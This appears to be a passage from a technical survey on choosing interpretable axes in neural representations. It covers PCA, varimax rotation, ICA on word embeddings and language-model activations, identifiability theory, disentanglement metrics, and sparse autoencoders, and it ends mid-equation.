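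Some properties that researchers care about, such as whether a statement is true, appear as directions in the residual stream. Many neurons and attention heads may contribute to such a direction, so a list of neurons can help explain where the direction came from even if no single neuron on the list represents the property.

The neuron basis doesn't cover attention heads. RelP treats attention weights as constants, so a circuit from Arora and colleagues can show which neurons mattered after a head moved information from "Dallas" to the end of the question, but not why the head attended to "Dallas".

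## Choosing axes by a statistical rule

The residual stream and the value vectors inside attention heads have no neurons, so a researcher who wants to interpret individual coordinates there has to choose the axes. One way is to collect many activation vectors, score every possible set of axes by a chosen criterion, and use the set that scores best. The result depends on the criterion, and for some data many sets of axes tie for the best score.

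### The directions of greatest variance

Principal component analysis (PCA) chooses axes by the variance of the data along them. The first axis is the direction of greatest variance, and each later axis is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all the earlier ones. If C is the covariance matrix of the activation vectors, which contains the variances and covariances of their coordinates, then the variance along a direction w of length 1 is wᵀCw. The PCA axes are the eigenvectors of C, the vectors that C scales without turning. The scaling factor for each eigenvector is its eigenvalue, which equals the variance along that axis.

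If all the eigenvalues differ, PCA's directions are unique except for their signs. If two are equal, every pair of perpendicular directions in their plane has the same variances, so PCA doesn't single out one pair. The yes/no features A and B from the two-feature example, each present half the time, produce this tie. When two eigenvalues are nearly equal, noise in the sample can determine the axes.

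### Loadings and rotation

Psychologists had to choose axes long before neural networks existed. In factor analysis, they explain people's scores on many tests by a few unobserved *factors*, such as verbal ability. The model for one person's scores x is

x = Λz + e,

where z lists the person's factors and e is noise specific to each test. The matrix Λ contains the *loadings*, the weight of each factor in each test. As with the linear autoencoder, rotating the factors and the loadings together leaves the scores unchanged.

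Suppose four tests have the loadings in the middle column below. Rotating the two factors by 45 degrees and reversing the sign of the second gives the loadings in the right column.

| Test | Original loadings | Rotated loadings |
|---|---|---|
| Vocabulary | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.85, 0) |
| Reading | (0.6, 0.6) | (0.85, 0) |
| Arithmetic | (0.6, −0.6) | (0, 0.85) |
| Algebra | (0.6, −0.6) | (0, 0.85) |

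The original factors look like a general ability that raises all four scores and a second trait that raises verbal scores and lowers numerical ones. The rotated factors look like separate verbal and numerical abilities. The two versions fit the data equally well. When the factors are uncorrelated and have variance 1, the predicted correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings on each factor, summed over the factors. For vocabulary and reading, this is 0.36 + 0.36 = 0.72 before the rotation and 0.85² ≈ 0.72 after it. For vocabulary and arithmetic, it is 0 before and after.

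PCA can't distinguish the two versions, because the directions that match them all have a variance of 1.72. If every verbal test had a correlation of just 0.01 with every numerical one, PCA would give the version with the general ability, whose two directions would have variances of 1.74 and 1.70.

### Simple structure and varimax

The psychologist Louis Leon Thurstone proposed choosing the rotation that leaves each test with as few nonzero loadings as possible, a pattern he called *simple structure*. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) describes how Thurstone did this by hand, using a scatter plot for each pair of factors. In a convincing plot, most points lie near the origin or along two "radial streaks", and the rotation aligns the streaks with the axes.

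In 1958, Henry Kaiser published a formula that a computer could maximise instead. *Varimax* takes the squared loadings on each factor, computes their variance across the tests, and adds up the results:

sum over factors of [average of a⁴ − (average of a²)²],

where a runs over the loadings on one factor. In the example, every squared loading is 0.36 before the rotation, so the total is 0. Afterwards, each factor has two squared loadings of 0.72 and two of 0, and the total is 0.26, the highest that any rotation can reach.

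Varimax therefore selects the verbal and numerical factors. It would do the same if a general ability acted on all four tests, because the loadings would be the same up to a rotation. The preference for zero loadings is an assumption about how abilities affect the tests, and the correlations between tests can't confirm it.

### The dispute over rotated factors

Thurstone recalled that simple structure met with "a storm of protest from the statisticians". Charles Spearman, another pioneer of factor analysis, was among those who objected that the data gave no reason to prefer one rotation over another. In 1956, Anderson and Rubin proved that all rotations fit equally well if the factors are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng point out that textbooks still present this result but recommend rotation anyway, because it often makes factors easier to interpret.

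A Gaussian cloud with equal variance in every direction looks the same after any rotation, because the density of points depends only on their distance from the centre. Even unlimited data could not reveal the axes that generated it. Maxwell's theorem states that no other distribution with independent coordinates has this symmetry. So if the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data contain information about the rotation, although the correlations do not.

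Rohe and Zeng show that varimax can use this information. They apply it to principal components rescaled to equal variance, which fixes the average of the squares. Only the fourth powers then matter, so varimax finds the rotation whose coordinates have the highest total kurtosis. If the factors are independent and each has a kurtosis above 3, this rotation recovers them, up to order and sign, given unlimited data. They also prove that the estimates approach the true factors as a dataset grows.

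They also prove that any variable with a finite fourth moment that is zero more than five-sixths of the time, but not always, has a kurtosis above 3. So when Thurstone looked for zeros, he was indirectly checking a condition that makes the rotation identifiable.

Rohe and Zeng recorded which of 102,660 words appeared in each of 300,000 New York Times articles. They computed 50 principal components, dropped 12 that a few articles dominated, and used varimax to rotate the leading eight of the rest. Plots of these components already showed radial streaks before the rotation, which aligned the streaks with the axes.

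So Anderson and Rubin's objection holds for Gaussian factors, but Thurstone's approach can work for sparse ones. The proof requires the factors to be independent, which is doubtful for human abilities and for many properties of text. The amount of data also matters. *Discussion of "Vintage factor analysis with Varimax performs statistical inference"* (2022) shows when varimax succeeds or fails as the number of factors grows or their kurtosis approaches 3. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) presents a method that also assumes independence and high kurtosis but finds the axes one at a time.

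### How independent component analysis finds the axes

In this section, kurtosis is computed for one coordinate over many inputs, rather than over the entries of one activation vector as in the test of the residual stream. If a variable is zero 90% of the time and otherwise drawn from a Gaussian with variance 1, its square averages 0.1 and its fourth power averages 0.3, so its kurtosis is 0.3/0.1² = 30.

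Adding independent variables together brings the result closer to a Gaussian. If a coordinate is a weighted sum of n such variables, and the squares of the weights w₁, …, wₙ add up to 1, then

kurtosis = 3 + 27(w₁⁴ + … + wₙ⁴).

An equal mix of two variables has a kurtosis of 16.5, and an equal mix of a hundred has about 3.3. The sum of the weights' fourth powers, and so the kurtosis, is largest when one weight is 1 or −1 and the others are 0. Turning an axis to raise its kurtosis therefore moves it towards one of the original variables.

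*Independent component analysis* (ICA) assumes that the data are x = Ms, where s lists independent sources with variance 1 and M is an unknown invertible matrix. The first step, *whitening*, subtracts the mean and applies a matrix K that makes the coordinates uncorrelated, each with variance 1. The covariance matrix is then (KM)(KM)ᵀ = I, so KM is orthogonal and only a rotation is still unknown. ICA searches for the rotation that makes the coordinates as far from Gaussian as possible. Whitening lets ICA undo any invertible mixing, not just a rotation.

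In 1994, Pierre Comon showed that the data determine the sources up to their order, sign and scale, as long as at most one source is Gaussian. One Gaussian source is allowed because its axis is the only one left once the others are found. Two Gaussian sources form a round cloud in their plane, so no axes in that plane stand out. The guarantee covers only linear mixing, since nonlinear mixing requires stronger assumptions.

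Many ICA programs replace kurtosis with another measure of distance from a Gaussian, partly because some non-Gaussian variables, like the earlier pattern of 1s, −1s and 0s, have a kurtosis of exactly 3. A mix of such variables also has a kurtosis of 3 at every angle, so kurtosis can't be used to find the axes.

### Axes that recur across languages

*Discovering Universal Geometry in Embeddings with ICA* (Yamagiwa, Oyama and Shimodaira, 2023) applied ICA to 300-dimensional word embeddings. The resulting axes often had a clear theme. For example, "ferrari" had large values on two axes, one for cars and one for Italian words.

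They compared several methods by adding an unrelated word to the top five words on each axis and measuring how clearly it stood out. ICA scored 1.57, varimax 1.26, PCA 1.13, and whitened coordinates without a search for better axes 1.04. The choice of axes affected the scores here, even though the test relies on top examples, which made random directions in BERT look as meaningful as single coordinates.

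A translation test gives better evidence that the axes come from the data. Yamagiwa and colleagues ran ICA separately on each language's embeddings and used known translations only to match the axes across languages. They measured how often an English word's best match was a correct translation, averaged over five languages. They repeated the test after multiplying each language's embeddings by a different random matrix, which rotated and rescaled them.

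| Method | Original embeddings | After random mixing |
|---|---|---|
| Best linear map, fitted to translations | 84.7% | 55.3% |
| Best rotation, fitted to translations | 85.0% | 18.7% |
| ICA | 19.5% | 18.6% |
| PCA | 0.9% | 0.6% |

The random matrices barely affected ICA, as expected from the whitening argument, but they ruined attempts to match languages by rotation. ICA's accuracy is low compared with methods fitted to translations, but about 20 times PCA's. Directions along which the data are far from Gaussian recur across languages much more than high-variance directions do.

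### ICA on language model activations

The early comparison of automatic descriptions found ICA directions no easier to describe than neurons. Liu and Han (2026), in *ICA Lens*, argue that standard ICA software has made the method look worse than it is. With a million activation vectors per layer from GPT-2 Small, ICA passed the usual convergence test in only 2 of the 12 layers. Rescaling every vector to length 1 raised this to 8, and requiring only 95% of the components to converge raised it to 10. For the remaining two layers, they reduced the number of components.

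In GPT-2 and two newer models, ICA directions had much higher kurtosis than random directions or those of sparse autoencoders. This mostly confirms that the algorithm works, since ICA searches for directions far from Gaussian. Human labels are more informative. Experts examined 150 randomly chosen components and labeled 127 with high confidence. For each of these, a second expert wrote sentences that should activate it and similar ones that should not. The results fully supported 121 labels and partly supported the other six. One component responded strongly to "after" in "The puppy ran after the ball" but hardly at all when "through" replaced it.

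The audit covered only ICA components, so we don't know how many random directions would have passed. Liu and Han also found that components with higher kurtosis needed less of the preceding text to activate, with rank correlations between −0.41 and −0.50. A search for high kurtosis may therefore favour features tied to single words and short phrases over those that depend on a whole passage.

### Rotating a neuron's weights

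Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026), in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, look for high kurtosis in a model's weights instead of its activations. Their method, ROTATE, multiplies a weight vector w from an MLP neuron by the unembedding matrix, which gives one number for each token. The kurtosis of these numbers is high if a few tokens, such as "ride", "riding" and "rides", have values far from the rest. This measure doesn't depend on the arbitrary axes of the residual stream, because rotating the stream rotates w and the unembedding matrix together.

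ROTATE searches for a rotated copy v of w that minimises

1 − cos(v, w) − λ log(1 + excess kurtosis of v over the vocabulary),

where cos(v, w) is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors and λ sets the importance of kurtosis. A rotation can turn w into any vector of the same length, so only the cosine term keeps v close to the neuron. After each search, Avrahamy and colleagues hide the tokens that stand out most and search again, up to 50 times. They call the resulting directions *vocabulary channels*. The channels of a neuron can overlap, so they don't form a rotated basis for the layer.

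To test each channel, Avrahamy and colleagues had a language model write 40 sentences that matched its description and 40 that did not. The neuron responded significantly more to the matching sentences for 46% to 71% of channels, depending on the model and layer. For sparse autoencoder features chosen to match the same neurons, the figure was 33% to 49%, and for a random baseline it was 17% to 25%. FastICA, a common ICA algorithm, did no better than chance when they ran it on the token embeddings most similar to a neuron's weights.

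Removing a channel from a neuron's weights nearly eliminated the neuron's activation on inputs assigned to that channel but barely changed it on other inputs. This contrast arises partly because the test assigns each input to the channel it aligns with most.

One neuron in Gemma-2-2B activated positively on text about negation and negatively on phrases about delay, such as "it wasn't until 1817". ROTATE found separate channels for the two uses, which fits Cammarata's practice of counting a neuron's positive and negative sides separately.

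Maximising kurtosis also leads to directions with no useful meaning. The search often ended at "glitch tokens" until Avrahamy and colleagues excluded them. These tokens rarely occur in training and have embeddings of extreme length. ROTATE can also miss functions that don't favour particular tokens, such as tracking position.

### When a rule selects the wrong axes

Varimax can choose slightly wrong axes even when the true loadings are sparse. *Beyond Vintage Rotation* (Cui, Chen and colleagues, 2026) attributes this to the shape of the criterion near zero. A small rotation turns a loading of 0 into a small number, whose fourth power is negligible, so the larger loadings determine the angle. If a fifth test, with loadings of 0.8 and 0.4, joins the four tests with rotated loadings above, varimax turns the axes another 3.6 degrees, and the loadings that should be 0 become about 0.05 in size.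 Testing more people would not remove this error, because it comes from the loadings themselves.

Cui and colleagues prove that every smooth criterion that is flat at zero has this bias for some sparse loadings. Their alternative, Folomin, penalises loadings with a function that has a sharp point at zero, like the absolute value, and levels off for large loadings. If enough tests depend on only one factor, the true loadings are a local optimum, so a search that starts close enough can find them. In their simulations, varimax was still fairly accurate. The bias matters most for confidence intervals, which can be centred on the wrong value.

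Correlated features cause a different error. PCA, ICA and varimax on whitened data all produce uncorrelated coordinates, so they can't give two correlated features a coordinate each. If the features have a correlation of 0.5, the closest uncorrelated coordinates each have a correlation of 0.97 with their own feature and 0.26 with the other. If the features have a correlation of 0.9, the figures are 0.85 and 0.53. *Oblique* rotations allow correlated factors, but the axes can then end up pointing in nearly the same direction.

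A rule that maximises kurtosis can select the wrong axes when features are dense. A yes/no feature present half the time has a kurtosis of 1, while an equal mix of two such features has a kurtosis of 2. In the two-feature example, the rule would therefore select the 45-degree rotation, with its misleading "A without B" and "A together with B". ICA avoids this mistake if it also treats kurtosis below 3 as non-Gaussian. For yes/no features, kurtosis falls below 3 once the feature is present on more than about 21% of inputs.

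None of these methods can separate more features than there are dimensions. Suppose five independent features, each zero 90% of the time and otherwise Gaussian, lie along the five directions of a pentagon in a plane. The variance is the same in every direction, so PCA cannot determine the axes. The kurtosis is also the same in every direction, about 11, so varimax on the activations and kurtosis-based ICA cannot determine them either, even though the data are far from Gaussian. Another measure of non-Gaussianity might differ between directions, but using it would still give only two axes for five features. Giving each feature its own direction requires a dictionary with more entries than the space has dimensions.

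## What must be assumed before data can determine individual latent variables

Independent component analysis is guaranteed to recover latent variables only when they are mixed linearly, and few real processes mix their causes this way. For example, when a lamp moves across a room, the brightness of each pixel in an image of the room changes nonlinearly with the lamp's position. Recovering the latent variables in such cases requires other assumptions in place of linearity.

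*Latent variables* are unobserved quantities assumed to have generated the data. For rendered images, they might be the position, size and colour of each object. A generator g turns the latent variables z into an observation x = g(z), and a network turns x into an activation vector, written h(z) because x depends on z. Latent variables are *identifiable* if the data and the stated assumptions determine them, apart from harmless changes such as their order.

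### Grades of identifiability

Theorems differ in how much they leave undetermined, and so in which claims about features they support.

| Left undetermined | What the activation vector looks like | What a researcher can claim |
|---|---|---|
| Any invertible map | h(z) = f(z), where f may be nonlinear | The activations contain the information, but reading it may take a complicated decoder |
| Any invertible linear map | h(z) = Az | A linear probe on all coordinates can read each latent variable |
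| Any invertible map within each subspace | Each group of coordinates depends on one group of latent variables | A group of coordinates represents one object, say, but single coordinates in it have no fixed meaning |
| Reordering and rescaling | Each coordinate is one latent variable times a constant | Each coordinate represents one feature |

Recovery up to subspaces allows a nonlinear map within each subspace, and linear recovery allows mixing between subspaces, so neither implies the other. Naming a coordinate from its top examples, or ablating it to remove one feature, requires recovery up to reordering and rescaling. With only linear recovery, a coordinate usually mixes many latent variables, as the rotated coordinates in the two-feature example mixed A and B.

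### Mixing the latent variables without changing the data

In 1999, Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen showed that independence alone cannot identify the sources when the mixing is nonlinear. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, give an explicit way to mix all the latent variables without changing the data. It works for any independent latent variables with a probability density:

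1. Replace each variable's value with the probability that the variable is no larger than that value. Every variable is now uniform between 0 and 1.
2. Stretch each uniform variable into a standard Gaussian.
3. Rotate the Gaussian variables with an orthogonal matrix that has no zero entries.
4. Undo step 2 and then step 1, one coordinate at a time.

Only step 3 mixes the variables, and it leaves a round Gaussian distribution unchanged. The final variables therefore have the same distribution as the original ones.

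Two variables that are uniform between 0 and 1 can be converted to standard Gaussians, rotated by 45 degrees, and converted back to the range 0 to 1. This leaves the values (0.5, 0.5) unchanged. The values (0.9, 0.5) become (1.28, 0) as Gaussians, (0.91, 0.91) after the rotation, and (0.82, 0.82) after the conversion back. Changing only the first original variable therefore changes both new ones.

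If g makes images from the old variables, a second generator can produce the same images with the same frequencies by converting the new variables back into the old ones and then applying g. The images alone therefore cannot determine which set of variables is the true one. Linear ICA avoids this problem by assuming linear mixing, which rules out the second generator because its conversion is nonlinear.

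A representation is *disentangled* if each true factor has its own coordinate. Locatello and colleagues conclude that learning such a representation without labels requires assumptions about both the model and the data. The assumptions about the model lead training to particular axes, and those about the data ensure that these axes match the true factors.

### Twelve thousand training runs

Real images might have enough structure for training to find the right axes anyway. To test this, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 *variational autoencoders* (VAEs) on seven sets of simple images with known factors. A VAE encodes each input as a Gaussian distribution over possible codes, samples one code and decodes it. Its training loss combines the reconstruction error with a penalty on distributions that differ from a standard Gaussian. They compared six variants of this loss, each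 at six penalty strengths with 50 random seeds.

The choice of variant explained 37% of the variation in disentanglement scores on average. Variant and penalty strength together explained 59%, and the random seed accounted for the rest. Because of the seed, a run with a poor setting often scored higher than a run with a good one.

Locatello and colleagues found no label-free measure, such as reconstruction error, that reliably identified the good runs. They also selected the best setting in one test and compared it with a randomly chosen model in another. The selected setting did at least as well as the random model 81% of the time when only the seed changed, 59% when the images were different, and 55% when both the images and the scoring metric were different. A researcher whose data have no labels would therefore struggle to tell a disentangled run from a mixed one.

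A penalty may work as intended but act on the wrong quantity. Stronger penalties generally made the coordinates of the sampled codes less correlated. But researchers usually read the mean of each code's distribution instead of a sample from it, and the coordinates of these means generally became more correlated.

### How disentanglement scores react to rotation

Most disentanglement scores compare single coordinates with the true factors, so they depend on the basis. The *mutual information gap* (MIG) finds the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor, subtracts the smaller amount of information from the larger, and divides the result by the factor's entropy. It then averages over all factors. The *SAP score* uses the gap in how well the two best coordinates predict a factor. *DCI disentanglement* measures how much each coordinate's usefulness for prediction is concentrated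 on one factor.

In the two-feature example, the first original coordinate carries one bit of information about A and the second carries none, so the MIG is 1. After the 45-degree rotation, each coordinate carries half a bit about A, so the MIG is 0, although a linear probe on both coordinates still detects A every time.

The same happens in trained networks. *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026) scored frozen representations of images before and after a rotation chosen to separate the factors. The images came from 3DShapes, a set of rendered rooms that vary in six factors, such as wall colour and object size.

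| Score, averaged over 20 runs | Before rotation | After rotation |
|---|---|---|
| Mean correlation between each factor and its matched coordinate | 0.640 | 0.921 |
| DCI disentanglement | 0.298 | 0.901 |
| MIG | 0.069 | 0.419 |
| SAP | 0.212 | 0.842 |
| Variance of the factors explained by a linear readout of all coordinates | 0.861 | 0.861 |

A low disentanglement score is therefore poor evidence that a network has failed to learn the factors, because changing the coordinates can triple the score without further training.

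The scores also measure different properties. If two coordinates both carry A and nothing else, the MIG for A is 0, but a score called Modularity is perfect, because it measures only whether each coordinate depends on a single factor. Locatello and colleagues found that Modularity was the only one of six scores that didn't correlate with the rest. The longer version of their study, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), reports systematic differences between scores.

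### The shortcut that gives VAEs their axes

VAEs and their variants did better on these scores than rival methods, which is surprising because their idealised loss does not change when the code rotates. Rolínek, Zietlow and Martius (2018), in *Variational Autoencoders Pursue PCA Directions (by Accident)*, trace the preference for particular axes to a modelling shortcut. The encoder produces a variance for each coordinate but no correlations, so the cloud of codes for each input has to line up with the coordinate axes. They assume the original designers chose this for convenience.

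The alignment matters because the penalty limits how precise the code can be. The error is lowest when the coordinates whose noise does the most damage have the most precision. In an example from Rolínek and colleagues, a decoder turns the code (x, y) into (4x + y, −3x + y, 5x − y). If the noise in x has variance s and the noise in y has variance t, they add

(4² + 3² + 5²)s + (1² + 1² + 1²)t = 50s + 3t

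to the average squared error. If the penalty fixes the product st at 1, the smallest possible error is 2√(50 × 3), or about 24.5.

If we rotate the code by 45 degrees and adjust the decoder to match, the coefficients change from 50 and 3 to 30.5 and 22.5, which raises the smallest error to 52.4. The best axes are about 5 degrees from the original axes and give an error of about 23.2. At that angle, the two coordinates change the output in perpendicular directions. A VAE therefore tends towards the kind of axes that PCA would choose near each input.

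The preference largely disappeared when Rolínek and colleagues let the clouds tilt in any direction. On synthetic data with a linear generator, the disentanglement score was 0.99 for a VAE whose clouds had to align with the axes, 0.71 for one whose clouds could tilt, and 0.71 for a plain autoencoder. On dSprites, a set of images of simple shapes, the scores were 0.33, 0.12 and 0.09, in the same order.

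This explanation is compatible with the impossibility theorem, because the shortcut is an assumption about the model. The resulting axes match the true factors only if the factors affect the output in perpendicular directions. If two factors have equally strong effects, the shortcut cannot separate them, just as PCA cannot separate directions of equal variance.

### Labels and time as extra information

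The mixing construction only has to preserve one distribution. If the latent variables have a different distribution for each value of an observed label, the same mixing would have to preserve all of those distributions.

Suppose two independent Gaussian variables both have variance 1 during the day, but at night the first has variance 4 while the second stays at 1. Rotating them by 45 degrees doesn't change their daytime distribution, but at night the rotated variables have a correlation of 0.6. A method that requires independence within each label can therefore rule out the rotation. In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and others applied this idea to VAEs by making the assumed distribution of the latent variables depend on an observed label.

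Changes over time can provide similar information. If one variable changes slowly and another quickly, each rotated variable is correlated with the other's past, while the true variables are not. If both change at the same rate, this correlation disappears and the rotation again can't be detected.

### Classification recovers a linear mixture

Labels can also serve as the training target. Zhou and Klindt (2026), in *Complete or Sparse*, consider a network that classifies inputs using a linear readout of m activations. They assume that the generator is invertible and that the log-ratio of any two true class probabilities is a weighted sum of the latent variables. The classes depend on n′ independent weighted sums of the n latent variables, where n′ is at most n.

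If m is at least n′, the network can match the true probabilities exactly, so at the lowest possible loss it does. For classes 1 and 2, matching the log-ratios means that

(u₁ − u₂)ᵀh(z) = (w₁ − w₂)ᵀz,

where u₁ and u₂ are the classes' weights in the network's readout, and w₁ and w₂ are their weights in the true process. Both sides are linear. Combining the equations for all pairs of classes gives h(z) = Az + ν(z), where the readout ignores ν(z). The network has therefore recovered everything that matters for the classes, up to a linear map.

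Predicting the next token is also classification, with one class per token, so the same argument applies if the true token probabilities have the assumed form. Lee and Kondor's linear map between language models with identical outputs does not require this assumption, but it relates the models to each other rather than to the process that produced the text.

Assuming that the log-ratios are linear in the latent variables rules out nonlinear mixtures of them, but linear mixtures satisfy the same assumption with different weights. Classification alone therefore cannot determine the axes.

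### Too few dimensions

Zhou and Klindt prove that if m is smaller than n′, the best encoder is generally nonlinear. A linear encoder would map some inputs with different class probabilities to the same activation vector. A small nonlinear change in how it maps those inputs could then lower the loss.

The tests used n′ = 8, between 2 and 10 activations, and latent variables drawn from three distributions. With fewer than 8 activations, a nonlinear encoder always matched the true probabilities better than a linear one. With 8 or more, both matched them almost perfectly.

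The theorem requires the latent variables to fill a region of space with positive density. Exactly sparse variables don't, because at least one of them is always zero. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out superposition, which researchers proposed for sparse features with fixed directions.

### One latent variable per neuron

Zhou and Klindt next look for conditions under which each neuron recovers a single latent variable. They now assume that the class is chosen first and determines how large each latent variable tends to be, as when someone decides to write a 7 and then draws it. Within a class, the latent variables are independent, never negative, and exponentially distributed, so small values are the most common. All classes are equally likely and have the same conditional entropy, so the latent variables are equally unpredictable in each. The layer has exactly one neuron per latent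 variable, and activations can't be negative.

Among equally accurate networks, Zhou and Klindt choose the one with the lowest *energy*, the average squared length of the activation vector. They also fix the total variance within classes, because otherwise shrinking every activation would lower the energy.

The proof starts from linear recovery, h(z) = Az. No entry of A can be negative, because an input with only one active latent variable would then give some neuron a negative activation. Now suppose one neuron mixes two variables, so that its activation is az₁ + bz₂. If E stands for an average over inputs, the neuron's energy is

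a²E[z₁²] + b²E[z₂²] + 2abE[z₁z₂].

The fixed variance determines the sum of the squared terms over all neurons, so only the last kind of term can change. That term is positive whenever a neuron mixes two variables, so at the lowest energy each neuron must represent exactly one latent variable, up to a positive scale.

Zhou and Klindt tested the prediction with five latent variables, 100 classes and ten random seeds. All the networks recovered the variables almost perfectly up to a linear map. To test single neurons, they matched each neuron to one variable and averaged the correlations. Among networks with ReLU outputs, only three of ten reached an average correlation of 0.90 within a million updates without weight decay, while all ten reached it much sooner with weight decay of 0.03.

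Further tests, all with that weight decay, changed one assumption at a time:

| Change | Average correlation with the matched variable |
|---|---|
| None | 0.994 |
| Linear output, which allows negative activations | 0.968 |
| Latent variables with a correlation parameter of 0.5 | 0.968 |
| Conditional entropy that varies between classes | 0.662 |
| The same, with a bias term for each class in the readout | 0.962 |
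| 10% of latent values made negative | 0.770 |
| 50% of latent values made negative | 0.049 |

The latent variables' signs mattered far more than the neurons' signs. The energy argument may explain why: when latent variables take both positive and negative values, the average of z₁z₂ can be zero, and mixing them then takes no extra energy. The same argument could explain single neurons in a real network only if the network's latent variables behaved like amounts that are zero when absent and positive when present.

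### Sparse variables behind fewer measurements

In another setting, the class depends on the latent variables z only through the measurements A*z, where A* has fewer rows than there are latent variables. With 16 latent variables and 8 measurements, for example, no linear decoder can recover all 16 variables. A sparse z can still be recovered if no two sparse latent vectors give the same measurements. Zhou and Klindt guarantee this by requiring A* to satisfy the *spark condition*.

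They prove that the trained network's matrix A sends the same vectors to zero as A* does. So if different sparse vectors had different measurements, they also have different activation vectors once the part that the readout ignores is removed. The sparsest z that fits the activations is then unique.

However, the search requires the matrix A. When Zhou and Klindt supplied it, recovery was almost perfect with one, two or three active variables, while an ordinary linear decoder explained only about half the variance. When the method had to learn A from activations alone, as a sparse autoencoder does, the average correlation with the true variables was about 0.86 with one active variable and notably lower with two or three.

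### Tests on real networks and brains

Nobody knows the true latent variables of a real network, so Zhou and Klindt tested an indirect prediction. If interpretable neurons have recovered real latent variables, other systems trained on similar data should have similar neurons. They gave each neuron an automatic interpretability score and measured its highest correlation with any neuron in another system.

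In four image networks, more interpretable neurons had closer matches in the other network for all 12 ordered pairs. The pattern was weaker in three small language models given single common words. In recordings of 58 and 110 neurons from two macaques, the correlations between interpretability and closeness of match were 0.16 and 0.14, and neither was statistically significant.

These results fit the theory but don't test its central claim. Neurons that respond to simple, common patterns might be both easy to interpret and widely shared, whether or not they correspond to latent variables. Zhou and Klindt advise caution because real systems differ from their idealised setting.

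### When the distribution cannot determine the axes

A *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA) is a network that predicts the representation of one observation from the representation of a related one, without reconstructing pixels. LeJEPA, introduced in 2025, also pushes the representations towards a Gaussian distribution with equal variance in every direction. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero proved in 2026 that if the latent variables z are independent Gaussians that all change at the same rate, the best LeJEPA representation is h(z) = Qz for some orthogonal matrix Q.

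The coordinates of Qz are also independent Gaussians that change at that rate. No test of their distribution, at one moment or over time, can distinguish them from the latent variables.

DSReg instead uses the set of observed variables that each latent variable affects, which Zheng and colleagues call its *footprint*. Suppose position affects pixels 1 and 2, and colour affects pixel 3, for a total of three effects. After a 45-degree rotation, each new variable affects all three pixels, for a total of six. DSReg looks for the rotation with the fewest effects.

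Zheng and colleagues prove that minimising the number of nonzero effects that latent variables have on pixels recovers every variable, up to order and sign, if no two variables affect exactly the same set of pixels and effects on the same pixel don't cancel in fixed proportions. These sets may overlap, and one may contain another, as when lighting affects every pixel and an object affects only some. In practice, DSReg estimates the effects with local regressions and minimises the sum of their absolute values, because that is easier than minimising the number of nonzero effects.

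In a test with exactly Gaussian latent variables, the unrotated coordinates had an average correlation of 0.65 with their matched variables. PCA, varimax and FastICA gave 0.62 to 0.64, while DSReg, given the exact effects, reached 0.90. When two variables had the same footprint, DSReg recovered their shared plane but not the axes within it.

DSReg cannot fix a representation that isn't already close to linear. It reached a correlation of 0.60 on a version of dSprites where a linear readout explained only about 53% of the variance in the factors. All the tests used simulated or rendered data.

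### Factors defined by their effects

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) generalises the idea of identifying factors by what they do. Each factor can have several dimensions, such as the position, shape and colour of one object. The theorems show that factors can be recovered up to subspaces, even if they are statistically dependent. Each theorem requires that no factor can be split further into independent parts, and some require additional conditions on the generator.

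| Type of independence | Condition for images | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Disjoint effects | No pixel responds to two objects | Shadows, reflections, transparency and partial occlusion |
| Mutual non-inclusion | Neither factor's affected pixels all lie within the other's | An object visible only through its reflection |
| Sparsity gap | Any basis that mixes the objects has more nonzero effects | Possibly when objects share more than half of their affected pixels, if each has one latent variable |
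| Additive effects | The image is a sum of separate contributions from each object | Generally shadows, reflections and partial occlusion |

Disjoint effects is the strictest condition and implies the others. The sparsity gap allows much more overlap, but it's too hard to optimise directly. Matthes and colleagues instead tried a simpler training penalty, which worked when overlap was small but led to poor solutions more often as overlap grew.

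The first three conditions in the table, like DSReg, depend on the basis of the observations. Rotating the pixel values first would make each latent variable affect nearly every new coordinate, and the sparse pattern would disappear. These methods therefore use the pixel axes to determine the latent axes. That makes sense for images, where neighbouring pixels often belong to one object, but it's less clear which observed variables to use for a language model. The additive condition doesn't depend on the pixel axes, because rotating a sum of separate contributions gives another sum of separate contributions.

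### Whether true latent variables exist

All these recovery theorems assume that latent variables of a particular kind generated the data. For rendered images they did, because a programmer chose the factors, but other choices may be equally valid. A programmer would probably describe a shape's position by its horizontal and vertical coordinates, but its coordinates along the two diagonals contain the same information. If the shapes are scattered evenly over a round area, their distribution is the same in both pairs of coordinates. Footprints can't distinguish the pairs either, because movement in any direction can affect any pixel that the shape can reach. A network that represented position along the diagonals would describe the images just as accurately but have a lower MIG.

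For natural images and text, nobody has a list of the underlying factors to compare with. Zhou and Klindt consider the largest gap in their theory to be whether a true sparse generating process exists, which is perhaps "a philosophical question that no amount of data or theory will settle."

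## Checking whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary is unique

Even without a list of true features, a researcher can check whether a method finds the same features when run twice. This check is especially important for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because their features don't have to lie along any of the network's privileged axes.

### What an SAE computes

An SAE turns an activation vector h into a longer list of numbers z, its *code*, and rebuilds h from that code:

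z = σ(Eh + b)

ĥ = Dz + c

Training sets the encoder matrix E, the decoder matrix D and the offsets b and c. A function σ, such as ReLU, sets most entries of the code z to zero. Each column of D is the direction of one dictionary feature, and the matching entry of z is its activation. D can have far more columns than h has coordinates.

Many SAEs minimise the average of

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ(z₁ + … + zₙ)

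over a large set of activation vectors. The first term is the reconstruction error, and the second is a sparsity penalty whose strength is λ. The columns of D must have length 1. Otherwise, as Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, explain, rescaling D could make the penalty as small as desired. A *TopK* SAE needs no penalty, because it keeps the k largest entries of the code and sets the others to zero.

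Now rotate the layer, so that Qh takes the place of h for some orthogonal matrix Q. If EQᵀ replaces E, QD replaces D and Qc replaces c, the code is

σ(EQᵀQh + b) = σ(Eh + b) = z,

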